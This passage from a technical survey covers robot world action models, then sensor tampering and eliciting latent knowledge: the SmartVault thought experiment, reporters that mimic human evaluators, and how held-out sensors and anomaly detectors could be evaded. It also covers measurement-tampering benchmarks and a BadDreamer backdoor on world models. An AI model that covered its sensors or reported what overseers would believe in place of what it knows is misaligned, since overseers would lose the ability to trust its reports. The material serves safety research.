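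The researchers compared this design with three variants built from the same parts. One generates video and actions together, one generates the video before the actions, and one is Fast-WAM without the video training. They tested all four on RoboTwin, a set of 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, and on LIBERO.

| Version | RoboTwin success | LIBERO success |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-WAM | 91.8% | 97.6% |
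| Video and actions together | 90.6% | 98.5% |
| Video first, then actions | 91.3% | 98.0% |
| Fast-WAM without video training | 83.8% | 93.5% |

Removing the prediction at run time made little difference to these averages, while removing it from training lowered them by 8 points on RoboTwin and 4 on LIBERO. In a towel-folding test on a real robot, the version without video training succeeded only 10% of the time. Fast-WAM took 190 milliseconds to choose its actions, compared with 810 for the video-first version. Yuan and colleagues suggest that video prediction may be useful mainly because of what the network learns from it during training.

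The averages are similar, but results on individual tasks differ widely. In clean scenes, Fast-WAM opened a microwave in 62% of trials, the video-first version in 54%, and the version that generates video and actions together in 3%. For pressing a stapler, the figures were 90%, 50% and 52%, respectively. The researchers trained each version separately, so some of these differences may come from chance variation in training, but the versions clearly don't behave identically.

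The test scenes also resembled the training scenes. Of the 27,500 RoboTwin demonstrations, 25,000 came from scenes with randomised backgrounds, clutter and lighting, like those in the harder half of the test. *GreenWAM* (Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a leaderboard that allows only 50 clean demonstrations per task, Fast-WAM succeeded in 77.8% of clean scenes but 1.9% of randomised ones. Several policies of other kinds also did badly in the randomised scenes, so we can't tell from the leaderboard whether the missing prediction caused Fast-WAM's low score. Finding out would require comparing policies that differ in little besides prediction.

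### The same comparison in unfamiliar settings

In *iWAM*, Kapoor, Sobol Mark and colleagues (2026) trained Fast-WAM and a video-first policy on DROID, a large collection of recordings from real robot arms, and tested both in places absent from the recordings. The two policies used the same video network and an action network of the same size. In one real-world task, Fast-WAM put at least one of three blocks into a bowl in 80% of trials but never all three, while the video-first policy placed all three in 85% of trials. Fast-WAM sometimes handled objects unrelated to the instruction.

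*What Makes World Action Models Generalize?* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2026) makes a more tightly controlled comparison. Its two policies differ only in whether the attention mask lets the action tokens attend to the future video tokens. The table shows results from both studies, with those from Zhou and colleagues first.

| Test | Success without a predicted future | Success with one |
|---|---|---|
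| LIBERO, familiar conditions | 96.9% | 97.8% |
| LIBERO-Plus, with changed cameras, lighting, layouts and so on | 53.8% | 67.7% |
| LIBERO, 10 demonstrations per task | 88.5% | 97.0% |
| Unseen group of tasks | 2.1% | 6.3% |
| Unseen group of tasks, with video of them but no actions | 5.9% | 69.9% |
| DROID policy, unfamiliar simulated scenes | 9.2% | 96.7% |
| DROID policy, unfamiliar real scenes | 13.3% | 80.0% |

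The fifth row is the most informative. In that row, both policies' video networks trained on footage of the new tasks, but neither action network received commands for them. The policy with access to the predicted future could turn what its video network had learned into movement, but the other almost never could.

These results are compatible with Fast-WAM's. In a familiar scene, the current frame nearly determines what the demonstrators did next, so a prediction adds little:

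p(a | o, v) ≈ p(a | o)

In an unfamiliar scene, the action network has few relevant examples, but the video network has also learned from a lot of general footage and may still predict a sensible course of events. Working out how to move the arm along a predicted path is easier than choosing the path. In support of this account, Kapoor and colleagues observe that their video model predicted plausible futures where Fast-WAM failed.

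The size of the benefit varies with the kind of change and the training method. On LIBERO-PRO, which alters objects, starting positions, wording and tasks, the video-first policy led by an average of 7 points when its video and action networks trained together, and by 3 points when the video network trained first and then stayed fixed. The DROID comparison sets a two-stage video-first policy against a Fast-WAM whose parts trained together, so the two differ in training method as well as access to the future. Kapoor and colleagues say a two-stage Fast-WAM did even worse on DROID, so the training method is unlikely to explain the gap of more than 60 points.

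### How complete the prediction has to be

The policies that did well in unfamiliar settings had access to a predicted future, but they may not have needed a finished video. Zhou and colleagues tested this by stopping the video network early. Their policy normally removes noise from the future frames in ten passes, and the action network uses the latest features after each pass. In the test, they ran the video network for one to ten passes, then held its features fixed while the action network finished. They changed nothing else and did not retrain the policy.

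On the first pass, the tokens for the future frames contain only random noise. Even so, a policy using only that pass beat the one without a predicted future by 8 to 90 points in four tests. The other nine passes added at most 1.8 points, and in one test they lowered the score slightly. So the action network benefits from the video network's first pass at predicting the future, but hardly at all from the finished frames. Zhou and colleagues built Simple-WAM, a policy that uses a single pass. It scored 79.5% on LIBERO-Plus and ran 3.8 times as fast as the version that finishes the video.

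This shortcut doesn't work everywhere. Kapoor and colleagues point out that one pass from pure noise can estimate only an average future. That average is a useful guide in LIBERO because the demonstrations are much alike. DROID's recordings vary more, and its futures generated from random noise differed from the recorded ones more than ten times as much as in LIBERO. A policy trained on one pass over random noise matched the video-first policy on LIBERO-PRO but succeeded less than 3% of the time in the DROID simulation.

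iWAM solves this with a video network that can jump in either direction between a future and the noise that would generate it. Training the action network takes three steps:

1. The video network converts the recorded future into its matching noise.
2. It makes one pass from that noise back toward the future.
3. The action network learns to produce the recorded actions from the video network's internal activations during that pass.

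The activations and the recorded actions therefore belong to the same future, which they wouldn't if the noise were random. At run time there is no recorded future, so the software draws random noise to select one of the possible futures. It then makes a single pass. Two versions of iWAM succeeded in 93.3% and 91.7% of the simulated DROID trials. On the real robot, the second version succeeded in 85% of trials, compared with 80% for the video-first policy, and took about a sixth as long to choose an action.

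These policies never finish a video, but an engineer could complete the noise removal afterwards to get one. With a policy like Simple-WAM, the resulting clip could be misleading. Suppose a robot is told to pick up one of two mugs. After one pass, the features may not determine which mug it will take. The finished video will show it taking one, while the action network may already have output actions for picking up the other. iWAM's noise corresponds to a particular future, so a video completed from the same noise should be a better guide to what the policy used. Wang, Cheng and colleagues report that ForeWAM, another recent WAM, also gives its policy predictive information without decoding future video.

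Fast-WAM's default setup provides even less to display. *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning* (2026) needed an adapted Fast-WAM interface to obtain predicted observations, which its own planner then used. Adding such an output to an ordinary Fast-WAM just for viewing would show what the network can predict, but the policy would choose the same actions without it.

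### Altering the predicted future

In *What Matters in Designing World Action Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the predicted future inside a running policy. They first built six policies that connect video and actions in different ways, and compared two pairs that differed mainly in whether the action tokens could use the predicted video. On LIBERO-Plus, the policies with access had success rates 16 and 15 percentage points higher than their counterparts. On RoboCasa-GR1, a benchmark of familiar tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, their success rates were 2 and 4 points lower.

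Each of these policies was trained separately, so the comparison can't show that the predicted future affected actions at run time. The researchers took the two policies with access and changed the latents of the predicted future, leaving the current frame alone. In one test, they mixed in fixed noise at up to 50% strength while preserving each channel's overall mean and variance. In the other, they swapped the two future time steps during the last quarter, the last half or all of denoising. The table shows the effect of the strongest version of each test.

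| Alteration | Change in actions, familiar tasks | Change in success, familiar tasks | Change in actions, LIBERO-Plus | Change in success, LIBERO-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | Under 1% | Little change | Under 1% | Little change |
| Swapped time steps | 2.3–2.4% | Down 6–11 points | 12.8–14.4% | Down 24–32 points |

The swap shows that the predicted future influences these policies' actions, and much more strongly in unfamiliar conditions. This fits the other studies, in which a predicted future helped most when conditions had changed.

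Tang and colleagues conclude that the policies depend on the order of events in the prediction and largely tolerate corruption of its exact content. The noise test supports only part of this conclusion. A WAM that denoises video and actions together routinely works with noisy futures, so it has probably learned to ignore such noise. A noisy latent of a gripper approaching the left-hand mug also still represents the left-hand mug. A stronger test of content would insert a clear prediction in which the gripper approaches the other mug, then check whether the real arm follows it.

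The swap has a weakness too. A future in which the later event comes first is unlike anything in training, and unfamiliar input can disrupt a network even if the network makes little use of the information in it. This disruption may cause some of the drop in success.

The study also shows that learning to predict video doesn't improve every policy, even though removing it from training hurt Fast-WAM badly. Using a different architecture, Tang and colleagues found that learning to generate video raised success on LIBERO-Plus from 78.0% to 81.2%, but a policy trained only to copy actions did best on the familiar humanoid tasks.

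### Agreement, accuracy and influence

A viewer who trusts a displayed future may be relying on any of three properties:

- **Agreement:** the video and the chosen actions describe the same movement.
- **Accuracy:** the video matches what the cameras record once the robot has acted.
- **Influence:** changing the video, with everything else held fixed, would change the actions.

A policy can have any of these without the others. An ordinary Fast-WAM with an added display might show videos that are accurate and agree with its actions, but the videos would not influence those actions because the mask blocks the route. The chicken wing prediction did influence the robot, which took its motion from the latents, but the decoded picture was inaccurate. If the arm moves exactly as shown but the mug slips out of its grip, the video agrees with the actions and doesn't match the outcome.

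Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Illusion*, measure agreement before the robot moves. Their method, WISE, has a WAM generate four pairs of video and actions. An inverse dynamics model estimates the robot's commands from each video, and the software compares them with the commands in the same pair:

agreement = ½ e^(−L) + ½ G

L is the average difference between the two sets of continuous commands, in standard deviations of the training data. G is the share of time steps at which the gripper states (open or closed) match. If the commands differ by half a standard deviation on average and the gripper states match in 28 of 32 steps, the agreement is ½(0.61) + ½(0.875), or about 0.74. WISE adds a score for whether the robot can safely carry out the commands and another for how much progress the video shows, then runs the pair with the highest total.

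On ten simulated tasks, WISE raised the success rate from 6% to 24%. Selecting by agreement alone gave 16%, and selecting by progress alone gave 20%. Each method had only 50 trials, so the differences between the selection methods could easily be due to chance. On LIBERO, with 2,000 trials per method, WISE raised success from 75.1% to 78.3%, only 0.9 points above selection by progress alone. Agreement may help to reject bad candidates, but these results are weak evidence that it adds much to a check on progress.

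WISE compares only the robot's own movement, so it can't detect when an object will behave differently than in the video. In one example, the predicted banana stays near the gripper while the real one moves away. Ahmed and colleagues note that a high score applies only to the generated pair and doesn't show whether the real scene will match it.

A WAM's video can also show success while its actions lead to failure. Qiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Achieve What You Imagined*, found that a WAM often generates convincing video of a completed task before it can produce actions that reliably complete it. They had a separate video model, Ctrl-World, predict the result of the WAM's actions, and trained the WAM to reduce the difference between that prediction and its own video. They trained only the part of the WAM that produces actions, so it couldn't reduce the difference by changing its video.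 Average success on four real tasks rose from 43.4% to 75.1%. The training also rewarded ending in a state that resembled a picture of the goal, so closer agreement between the WAM's video and its actions may account for only part of the gain.

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested whether such videos can help choose between possible actions. They had WAMs propose several actions from the same situation, scored the predicted outcomes, and compared the selected actions with the best choices based on the real outcomes. Choosing by score achieved little of the improvement that was available. Realistic video does not guarantee that the proposed actions lead to different results, that the predictions show those differences, or that the score ranks the better result higher, and a planner needs all three.

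### Do accurate predictions go with success?

GreenWAM is a WAM that predicts video alongside each batch of actions. Sidorov and colleagues decoded its predictions throughout RoboTwin trials and compared them with what the robot's head camera recorded after each batch. They measured the difference with LPIPS, which uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two images look to people. Lower values mean a closer match.

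In clean scenes like those in training, the success rate stayed between 86% and 96% except in the 6% of trials with the largest prediction error. In randomised scenes, it fell from 85% in the trials with the most accurate predictions to 27% in those with the least accurate, which made up a third of the trials.

The researchers also examined 20 failures of each kind. In 19 of the 20 from clean scenes, the video correctly showed the failure, such as blocks stacked in the wrong order or an object dropped beside its target. The policy carried out the actions anyway. It generates one video and one set of actions, and has no separate step that rejects a bad outcome. A person watching the videos could often have stopped the robot in time, although with a sample of 20, the true share of failures shown correctly could be as low as 75%.

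In 13 of the 20 failures from randomised scenes, the policy misinterpreted the changed scene. Sometimes the predicted video did not match what happened. In other cases, the video correctly showed the robot grasping a distracting object instead of the target, so a viewer who checked only whether the prediction came true would have approved the video.

Ruan, Hsiao and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Future Compatible?*, found a similar link in two other WAMs, one that produces video and actions together and one that derives actions from video. They measured accuracy with

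c = e^(−0.1 d)

where d is the mean squared difference between the latents of the predicted and real observations. They call this "action-state consistency", but since the score compares the prediction with the real result, it measures accuracy, not agreement in the sense that WISE checks. Using only this score, a simple classifier separated successful trials from failures with an AUC of 0.77 for the first WAM and 0.88 for the second. These figures cover only tasks in which successful trials had higher average scores than failures. Leaving out the tasks where the pattern was weaker or reversed makes the score look more useful than it would be on a new task.

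What Ruan and colleagues call background collapse explains the reversed cases. If a robot stalls in front of a tap it should turn on, nothing moves, and a prediction that nothing will move is almost perfectly accurate. A successful trial involves contact and motion, which are harder to predict. The remedy is to compare each prediction with a simple baseline, as Sidorov and colleagues did in one of their measurements. In successful clean trials, GreenWAM's median advantage over repeating the last real frame was 9.6 decibels, which means its squared error was about a ninth of the baseline's.

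A prediction can be checked only after the robot has acted. Zhang, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *World-Coherent Decoding*, therefore use the errors from earlier actions to train a small network that estimates the error of new predictions. Their WAM generates several futures, and the software picks one partly by its estimated accuracy and partly by how directly the action network arrived at its actions. In randomised RoboTwin scenes, this raised success from 55.8% to 60.9%. The WAM derives its actions from the chosen future, so picking a different video changes what the robot does. But the selection also takes the actions into account, so the gain doesn't come from the video alone.

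### Why the correlation doesn't show influence

The fall from 85% to 27% could occur even if the predicted video had no effect on GreenWAM's actions, because an unfamiliar scene can spoil both. The fall is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that GreenWAM relies on its predictions. Suppose a policy recognises the objects in half of 1,000 trials. Whatever the video shows, the policy succeeds in 92% of the trials where it recognises the objects and 20% of the others. The video is accurate in 90% of the trials where the policy recognises the objects and 10% of the others. The policy then succeeds in about 85% of the trials with accurate video and 27% of those with inaccurate video.

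| | Trials with accurate video | Successes | Trials with inaccurate video | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects recognised | 450 | 414 | 50 | 46 |
| Objects not recognised | 50 | 10 | 450 | 90 |
| Total | 500 | 424 (85%) | 500 | 136 (27%) |

These invented numbers reproduce both of GreenWAM's success rates without any influence from the video. Statisticians express the distinction with a "do" operator, which means that an experimenter sets something and leaves the rest alone. In this example,

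P(success | video is inaccurate) = 27%

P(success | do(make the video accurate)), in those same trials, = 27%

Correcting the video in the second group of 500 trials would help nobody, because the policy would still fail to recognise the objects.

Failure can also cause prediction errors. A dropped block may roll in an unpredictable direction, and the rest of the trial then counts as poorly predicted. To check for this, Sidorov and colleagues looked at only the first 100 steps of each randomised trial. Trials with accurate early predictions still succeeded about twice as often as those with poor ones, which makes it less likely that late failures explain the pattern. The check can't exclude a common cause, such as a scene that is difficult for the policy from the first frame.

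In another experiment, the researchers continued to train one copy of the policy partly on pure video prediction and another only on producing video and actions together. The first copy's success rate was 8 percentage points higher in the randomised trials, with no clear difference in clean scenes. Because the researchers controlled the training, this is good evidence that learning to predict video made the policy more robust. But the two tasks train a shared network, which may just have become better at recognising objects. Both copies also generate video when they act, so the comparison doesn't show whether either one uses that video to choose its actions.

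A direct test would alter the prediction, as Tang and colleagues did, but repair it instead of disrupting it. Researchers could take the randomised scenes with the worst predictions and record a successful run in each, for example by having a person control the robot. They could then restart the policy from the same position and replace its predicted latents with those of the successful run, leaving the current camera image and the instruction unchanged. If success rose from 27% toward 85%, the inaccurate predictions caused many of the failures. If it stayed near 27%, improving the video would make the display more accurate but not the robot more reliable.

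## Predicted camera footage when sensors can be tampered with

A more accurate video model generates frames closer to what the cameras will record, but the cameras may not record what is really there. Suppose a robot clearing a table pushes a cereal box in front of the camera. An accurate model will predict a picture of the box, and a judge looking for dirty mugs won't see any that are behind it. This is sensor tampering, an action or event that makes a sensor report something other than the true state of the world. It doesn't require an intention to deceive, because a robot that chooses plans by their predicted footage will block the camera whenever that plan scores highest.

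### The SmartVault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, set out the problem in a thought experiment. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which studies how to make advanced AI systems do what their developers intend. The SmartVault is an imaginary building that protects a diamond with a large array of sensors and machinery. An AI system operates it as follows:

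1. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and outputs what the camera would record next.
2. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict their ratings.
3. A search procedure compares many action sequences and carries out the one with the highest predicted rating.

People can understand a simple plan, such as closing a door, but many of the plans are too complicated to understand, so people judge them by the predicted footage. Some of those plans may replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera.

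In this example, a thief is on the way and the search compares four plans. A plan's footage score is the predicted chance that the video will show the diamond. The weaker predictor has not learned that a photograph in front of the camera can look like the room behind it.

| Plan | Footage score, weaker predictor | Footage score, accurate predictor | True chance that the diamond stays |
|---|---|---|---|
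| Do nothing | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Lock the door | 75% | 70% | 70% |
| Lock the door and sound an alarm | 85% | 90% | 90% |
| Put a photograph of the diamond over the lens | 5% | 99% | 40% |

With the weaker predictor, the search picks the alarm. With the accurate one, it picks the photograph, and the diamond's chance of staying falls from 90% to 40%. The accurate predictor has made no mistake, because the camera really will show a diamond 99% of the time. The trouble is that the score adds together two very different outcomes:

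P(footage shows diamond) = P(shows diamond, diamond there) + P(shows diamond, diamond gone)

The sum is 0.90 + 0 = 0.90 for the alarm and 0.396 + 0.594 = 0.99 for the photograph. A better predictor estimates the total more accurately, but the owner cares only about the first term.

The Doom controller's trick for making fireballs vanish worked only inside its model, but a plan that covers the lens also works on the real camera. The predicted and recorded frames would match, so comparing them, as Sidorov and colleagues did for GreenWAM, would not reveal the problem.

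A longer search makes tampering more likely. If 1 plan in 10,000 tampers with the camera and outscores every ordinary plan, a search through 100 random plans has a 1% chance of choosing tampering. With 10,000 plans the chance is 63%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%. A search that uses earlier scores to pick the next plan to try may find a tampering plan sooner.

LePlanner chooses actions whose predicted latents match those of a goal image, so a picture of the goal held up to the camera would match too. It can't hold up such a picture in its small simulated tasks, but a household robot that can move objects in front of its own camera might be able to.

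### Two reporters that fit the same labels

Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor already contains the information needed to detect the trick. It could hardly predict a steady picture of a diamond whatever the thief does unless it took the photograph into account. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a model to report what it has inferred about events that the footage doesn't show. "Latent" here means hidden from the people asking, not compressed into a numerical code.

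The argument is stronger for the tampering than for the diamond. Once the photograph covers the lens, the footage no longer depends on where the diamond is, so a model could predict the footage perfectly without tracking the diamond's location. Experiments are needed to determine how much video models retain about things out of view. But a reliable "no" to the question "Does the camera show what is in the room?" would be enough to reject the plan.

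To get such answers, developers could add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions. They would train it on situations that people understand, including obvious tampering, and hope that it also answers correctly when the tampering is undetectable. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into an answer. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions.

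| What happens | What the footage shows | Label in training | Direct translator: "Is the diamond there?" | Human simulator: "Is the diamond there?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and holds up a crooked photograph | Obvious photograph | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect photograph | Diamond | None | No | Yes |

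Let s be the predictor's internal state, v the predicted video and a the actions. The direct translator computes T(s) and the human simulator computes H(v, a). For every training example i with label yᵢ,

T(sᵢ) = H(vᵢ, aᵢ) = yᵢ

The two reporters differ only where people can't supply a correct label, so any training penalty that compares answers with labels is the same for both. More examples of the same kind would not distinguish them.

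Mistakes in the labels make the problem worse, because training then favours the human simulator, which copies them, over the direct translator. If perfect photographs fool the labellers on 10 of 1,000 examples, the human simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels and the direct translator only 990.

One proposed fix is to have a person tamper with the sensors and supply the labels, since that person knows what really happened. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with 100 software flaws that a person could find. The person tampering exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks only of flaws 12, 17 and 90 and notices nothing. A reporter that imitates the observer would get the label wrong, but one that imitates a person thorough enough to check all 100 flaws would get it right. That second reporter would still fail if the AI system exploited some property of computer memory that no person understands.

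### How much is a thought experiment

Nobody has built a SmartVault, and the objections to each remedy are mostly hypothetical failures. Christiano and colleagues treat their research as a game in which one player proposes a training method and another looks for any conceivable case that defeats it. One such case, however unlikely, is enough to reject the method. In their main case, both the predictor and the person reason with a Bayes net, a diagram whose arrows show which variables depend on which others. They acknowledge that a real predictor would be messier.

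Christiano and colleagues chose this standard because they fear that a method that works on today's systems may suddenly fail on far more capable ones. That concern is a reason to look for weaknesses early, but engineers can't use it to estimate how often training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which reporter would result from training.

### Adding sensors

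A second camera would catch the thief if the photograph covered only the first. If a random plan has a 1 in 100 chance of fooling any one camera, independently of the others, it has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of fooling three. That would be ample protection against accidents, but a search through 10 million plans would find, on average, ten that fool all three cameras, and the planner would favour them. Christiano and colleagues still recommend installing many independent sensors, but they object to relying on them, partly because the owner would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the vault's own AI system.

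A held-out sensor is one whose readings the predictor never learned to predict. A plan chosen for how it looks on the main camera was not selected to fool a hidden one, so the hidden camera may record the theft. Developers can also show its footage to the people who label the reporter's training examples. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals*, this could fail if the human simulator also learned to predict the hidden sensor, perhaps by inferring its location from the developers' past behaviour. Repeated use also weakens the check, because developers who discard every system the hidden camera catches and keep trying until one passes are selecting for systems that fool it.

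Developers could also move a camera around during training so that the predictor learns to generate the view from any position, then request views from places with no camera. The Alignment Research Center points out that every position in the training data had a real camera. If the predictor can detect that a requested position has no camera, it may treat the request as a sign that something odd has happened to the data. It may also correctly predict that the AI system would have found and tampered with a camera there.

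Another idea is to look for an experiment that exposes the trick, such as taking an X-ray of the room. An AI system that designs such experiments might propose one that creates suspicious evidence in an untouched room. Developers could guard against this by trusting only experiments that take fewer steps than tampering with the room would. But suppose a trick that takes 10N + 100 steps to set up takes N steps to expose. A simple trick of 200 steps then takes 10 steps to expose, while an elaborate one of 3,100 steps takes 300. Since 300 steps is enough time to set up a new simple trick, developers would not trust the experiment that exposes the elaborate one, and the room with the most thorough tampering would pass the test.

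Tampering can also happen too fast for the camera to record. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a thief who raises a screen showing a film of the diamond, taking half as long on each attempt. If the first attempt takes one second and the camera records 24 frames per second, the sixth takes 31 milliseconds and fits between two frames. The human simulator's answer flips from "gone" to "there" on that attempt, although the event has hardly changed. Developers could penalise a reporter whose answer changes sharply between similar internal states. However, an accurate reporter's answer would also have to change sharply if the predictor stored its conclusions in a form like sentences, where a tiny change such as adding "not" reverses the meaning.

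That idea came from a 2022 competition that drew 197 proposals. ARC awarded 32 prizes for proposals that survived the objections it had already published, then described a new way each of the main groups of proposals might fail.

### Normal footage with an abnormal cause

Developers could check how the predictor arrived at its picture instead of asking it a question. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes starting with footage known to be free of tampering and finding the mechanism inside the predictor that makes the diamond appear from one frame to the next. This might be a representation of an object that stays in place and reflects light into the camera. For each new plan, software would check whether the same mechanism accounts for the picture. If a thief swaps the diamond for an identical fake between frames, the picture doesn't change, but it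 now depends on the thief having matched the fake to the original.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, whereas the task here is to detect when the diamond appears on camera for an unusual reason. A fire drill with flashing lights is an unusual input, but the diamond still appears because it is in front of the camera. If someone covers the lens with a photograph of the diamond on a quiet night, the footage looks ordinary even though the camera is recording the photograph.

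The proposal depends on a precise definition of an explanation and a way to find explanations inside a large network. ARC had neither when it published the idea, and thought there was a good chance that finding them would be impossible. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) identifies a similar gap in current methods, which can pick out the active features in a network but not the active mechanisms.

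*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) uses influence functions instead of requiring a full explanation. These functions estimate how much a model's outputs on two inputs depend on the same parameters. The method treats an output as suspect if, by this measure, it has little in common with any trusted example.

### Tests on text

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduced four datasets for studying this problem. Each example has a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true answer that the detector doesn't receive in training. In the trusted examples, all the measurements are correct. The untrusted examples include fake successes, in which every measurement is positive but the true answer is no.

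| Dataset | Measurements | Source of fake successes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault (short programs) | Shine, hardness and printed name of the contents | Code that alters the readings or leaves a decoy | Four methods beat the simple baselines |
| Stories about an AI told to make a profit | GPT-4's predictions of what three checks by an auditor would find | The AI in the story forges the evidence | Methods using probes beat the baselines |
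| Text edited according to rules | Whether the result has three properties | Other rules add similar properties | Two of the methods beat the baselines |
| Computer functions | Results of test cases | A faulty function passes every test | No method beat the simplest baselines |

The researchers first trained a language model to predict the measurements, then looked for signs of tampering in its internal activations. Most of the methods used a probe, a small classifier trained on those activations. The method that did best on the stories trains its probe to tell failed tampering from trusted cases. In the vault programs, for instance, a thief's code might change the printed name to "Diamond" but not the hardness, so the measurements disagree. The probe then checks cases where all the measurements agree and flags those that resemble the failed tampering.

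This also suggests why it did poorly on the functions. A function with an innocent mistake often passes some tests and fails others, so disagreement between measurements is not evidence of tampering.

Roger and colleagues describe their success inconsistently. They write in their discussion that the best methods on the vault and story datasets almost match a probe trained on the true answers, but in their results section they write that none comes close. The vault test was also easier than a real one. It left out half of the generated data, the cases where the diamond stayed but at least one measurement would have been positive without it. The SmartVault is dangerous because a system searches for tampering that the detector would miss, but the test's examples were fixed in advance, so no system was searching.

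### Later tests, including video

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested an early form of mechanistic anomaly detection. The models answered questions correctly when the prompt mentioned Alice and followed a faulty rule when it mentioned Bob. The detector learned only from Alice's easy questions. It summarised the model's activations on each question as a list of numbers x and measured how far x was from the trusted examples:

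distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

Here μ is the trusted average and Σ describes how the numbers vary together. For a single number, the formula gives the distance in standard deviations.

A detector could do well on this test by noticing that the name had changed. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, therefore used 32 names and tested detectors on names that were not in the trusted examples, which usually made detection harder. Their best method averaged an AUC of 0.94 with one language model and 0.79 with another, but no detector worked for every model and task. The best method also had access to the unlabelled test examples, which a system meant to stop the first act of tampering would not have.

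The evidence from video is more limited. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (Chereddy, 2026) studied a video classifier that labels both a strike and a gutter ball as "bowling". The difference between its activations for the two clips grew from about 75 in the sixth of its 12 layers to over 250 in the last. Chereddy concludes that the model represents the outcome internally, although its label doesn't show it.

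But the study used only one clip of each kind. A probe distinguished them perfectly from the first layer, but Chereddy recognises that this result is misleading, since any two videos differ in many ways. The same objection applies to the growing difference. The footage also wasn't deceptive, because "bowling" was the right label for both clips.

*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) includes a test closer to staged footage, with 1,992 clips of pretended or failed actions, such as pretending to pick something up. V-JEPA, which learns by predicting latents, distinguished these from real actions better than models trained to reconstruct pixels. A careful viewer of such clips can see that the hand never takes hold of the object, but a perfect photograph placed over a camera lens offers no such clue.

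Attackers can also interfere with a world model from outside. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) describes an attack called BadDreamer, which adds a rider to the opening frames of training videos but not to the frames that follow, so the model learns to omit a clearly visible rider from its predictions. This attack makes the prediction wrong, whereas the SmartVault's prediction is right. The paper's tests did not include a car driving on the faulty predictions. Comparing each prediction with the next camera frame can help detect false input, but *Spoofing the Latent State* (2026) reports that this check catches an isolated false frame and misses many false sequences that are consistent from frame to frame.

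None of these video tests includes a planner that searches for good-looking footage and can tamper with its own camera. ARC suggested a small version, in which a robot pushes coloured rocks and a diamond around a grid watched by two cameras, with a pressure plate under the diamond. After 200 steps, a robber tries to steal the diamond. The robot can trap the robber or arrange for an object of the right colour and weight to replace the diamond. Success would be only a first step, since ARC expects such toy cases to be easy because a human simulator would probably be no simpler to learn than a direct translator.

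### What the causal diagrams prove

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., June 2026) states the argument about the two reporters mathematically, using causal influence diagrams. Arrows in these diagrams connect variables that represent facts about the world, an agent's decisions, and the reward it receives in training. In the vault example, one arrow runs from the diamond to the camera picture and another from the picture to the agent's answer. No arrow runs directly from the diamond to the reward, because the developers can't observe the diamond.

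People may lack knowledge even when they have all the agent's data. In one of Friedl and colleagues' examples, a drone sends its camera and lidar readings to a person who can't interpret the lidar points. The drone's software may estimate an object's size and distance far better than the person can.

They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the most probable one according to the agent's own model of the world. A football referee who trusts a linesman's rare mistake gives an honest answer that isn't truthful. In symbols, for a question about Y,

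honest answer = the y that maximises P_agent(Y = y | what the agent observes)

An evaluation simulator gives the answer that the evaluator would consider most probable:

simulated answer = the y that maximises P(Y = y | what the evaluator observes)

This is the human simulator in more general form, since the evaluator need not be a person. The main results concern "robustly capable" agents, which earn the highest possible expected reward however conditions change:

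- **Enough information and ability.** If an agent's observations are sufficient to identify the truth, then above some level of ability its honest answers are always truthful.
- **Mistakes in training.** If the evaluator makes mistakes that an agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator.
- **Perfect training.** If the evaluator is always right in training but wrong in some other situation, a method that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent.

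The result about mistakes follows almost directly from the definitions. An honest agent loses reward whenever the evaluator is wrong, so it can't earn the most reward. But if the mistakes are random and unpredictable, an honest agent may still earn the most.

The table of vault answers corresponds to the result about perfect training. The two reporters agree on every labelled row and differ on the last, so a method that uses only the labels has no basis for choosing between them. The proof covers any environment with this ambiguity, not just Bayes nets in a vault, but it doesn't show how likely training is to produce a simulator.

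Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so that "the diamond" means the same thing to both. Christiano and colleagues see the possibility that it means different things as a central difficulty. For their results about ability and mistakes, Friedl and colleagues also assume a single decision that affects only the agent's reward, which fits a reporter answering a question better than a planner operating a vault.

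The paper's title is stronger than its theorem, which rules out a guarantee of honesty only for methods that don't favor one agent over another that performs equally well. Real training may favor simpler solutions, and the direct translator could be the simpler one. Developers could also use evidence other than the agent's answers, such as its internal activations. The theorem doesn't rule out such methods, but Friedl and colleagues don't offer one that works.

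## Reading physical quantities from a video model's activations

Developers who can't rely on a model's answers can examine its activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a neural network passes to later layers. Researchers have searched video models' activations for physical facts about a scene, such as how fast a ball is moving or whether it has just passed through a wall.

A video model's activations may contain a physical quantity even if the model doesn't use it to generate the next frame. That may be enough for an engineer who only wants a warning that a clip is faulty. But an engineer who wants to correct the video by editing the activations needs the quantity to affect the frames.

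### Linear probes and their controls

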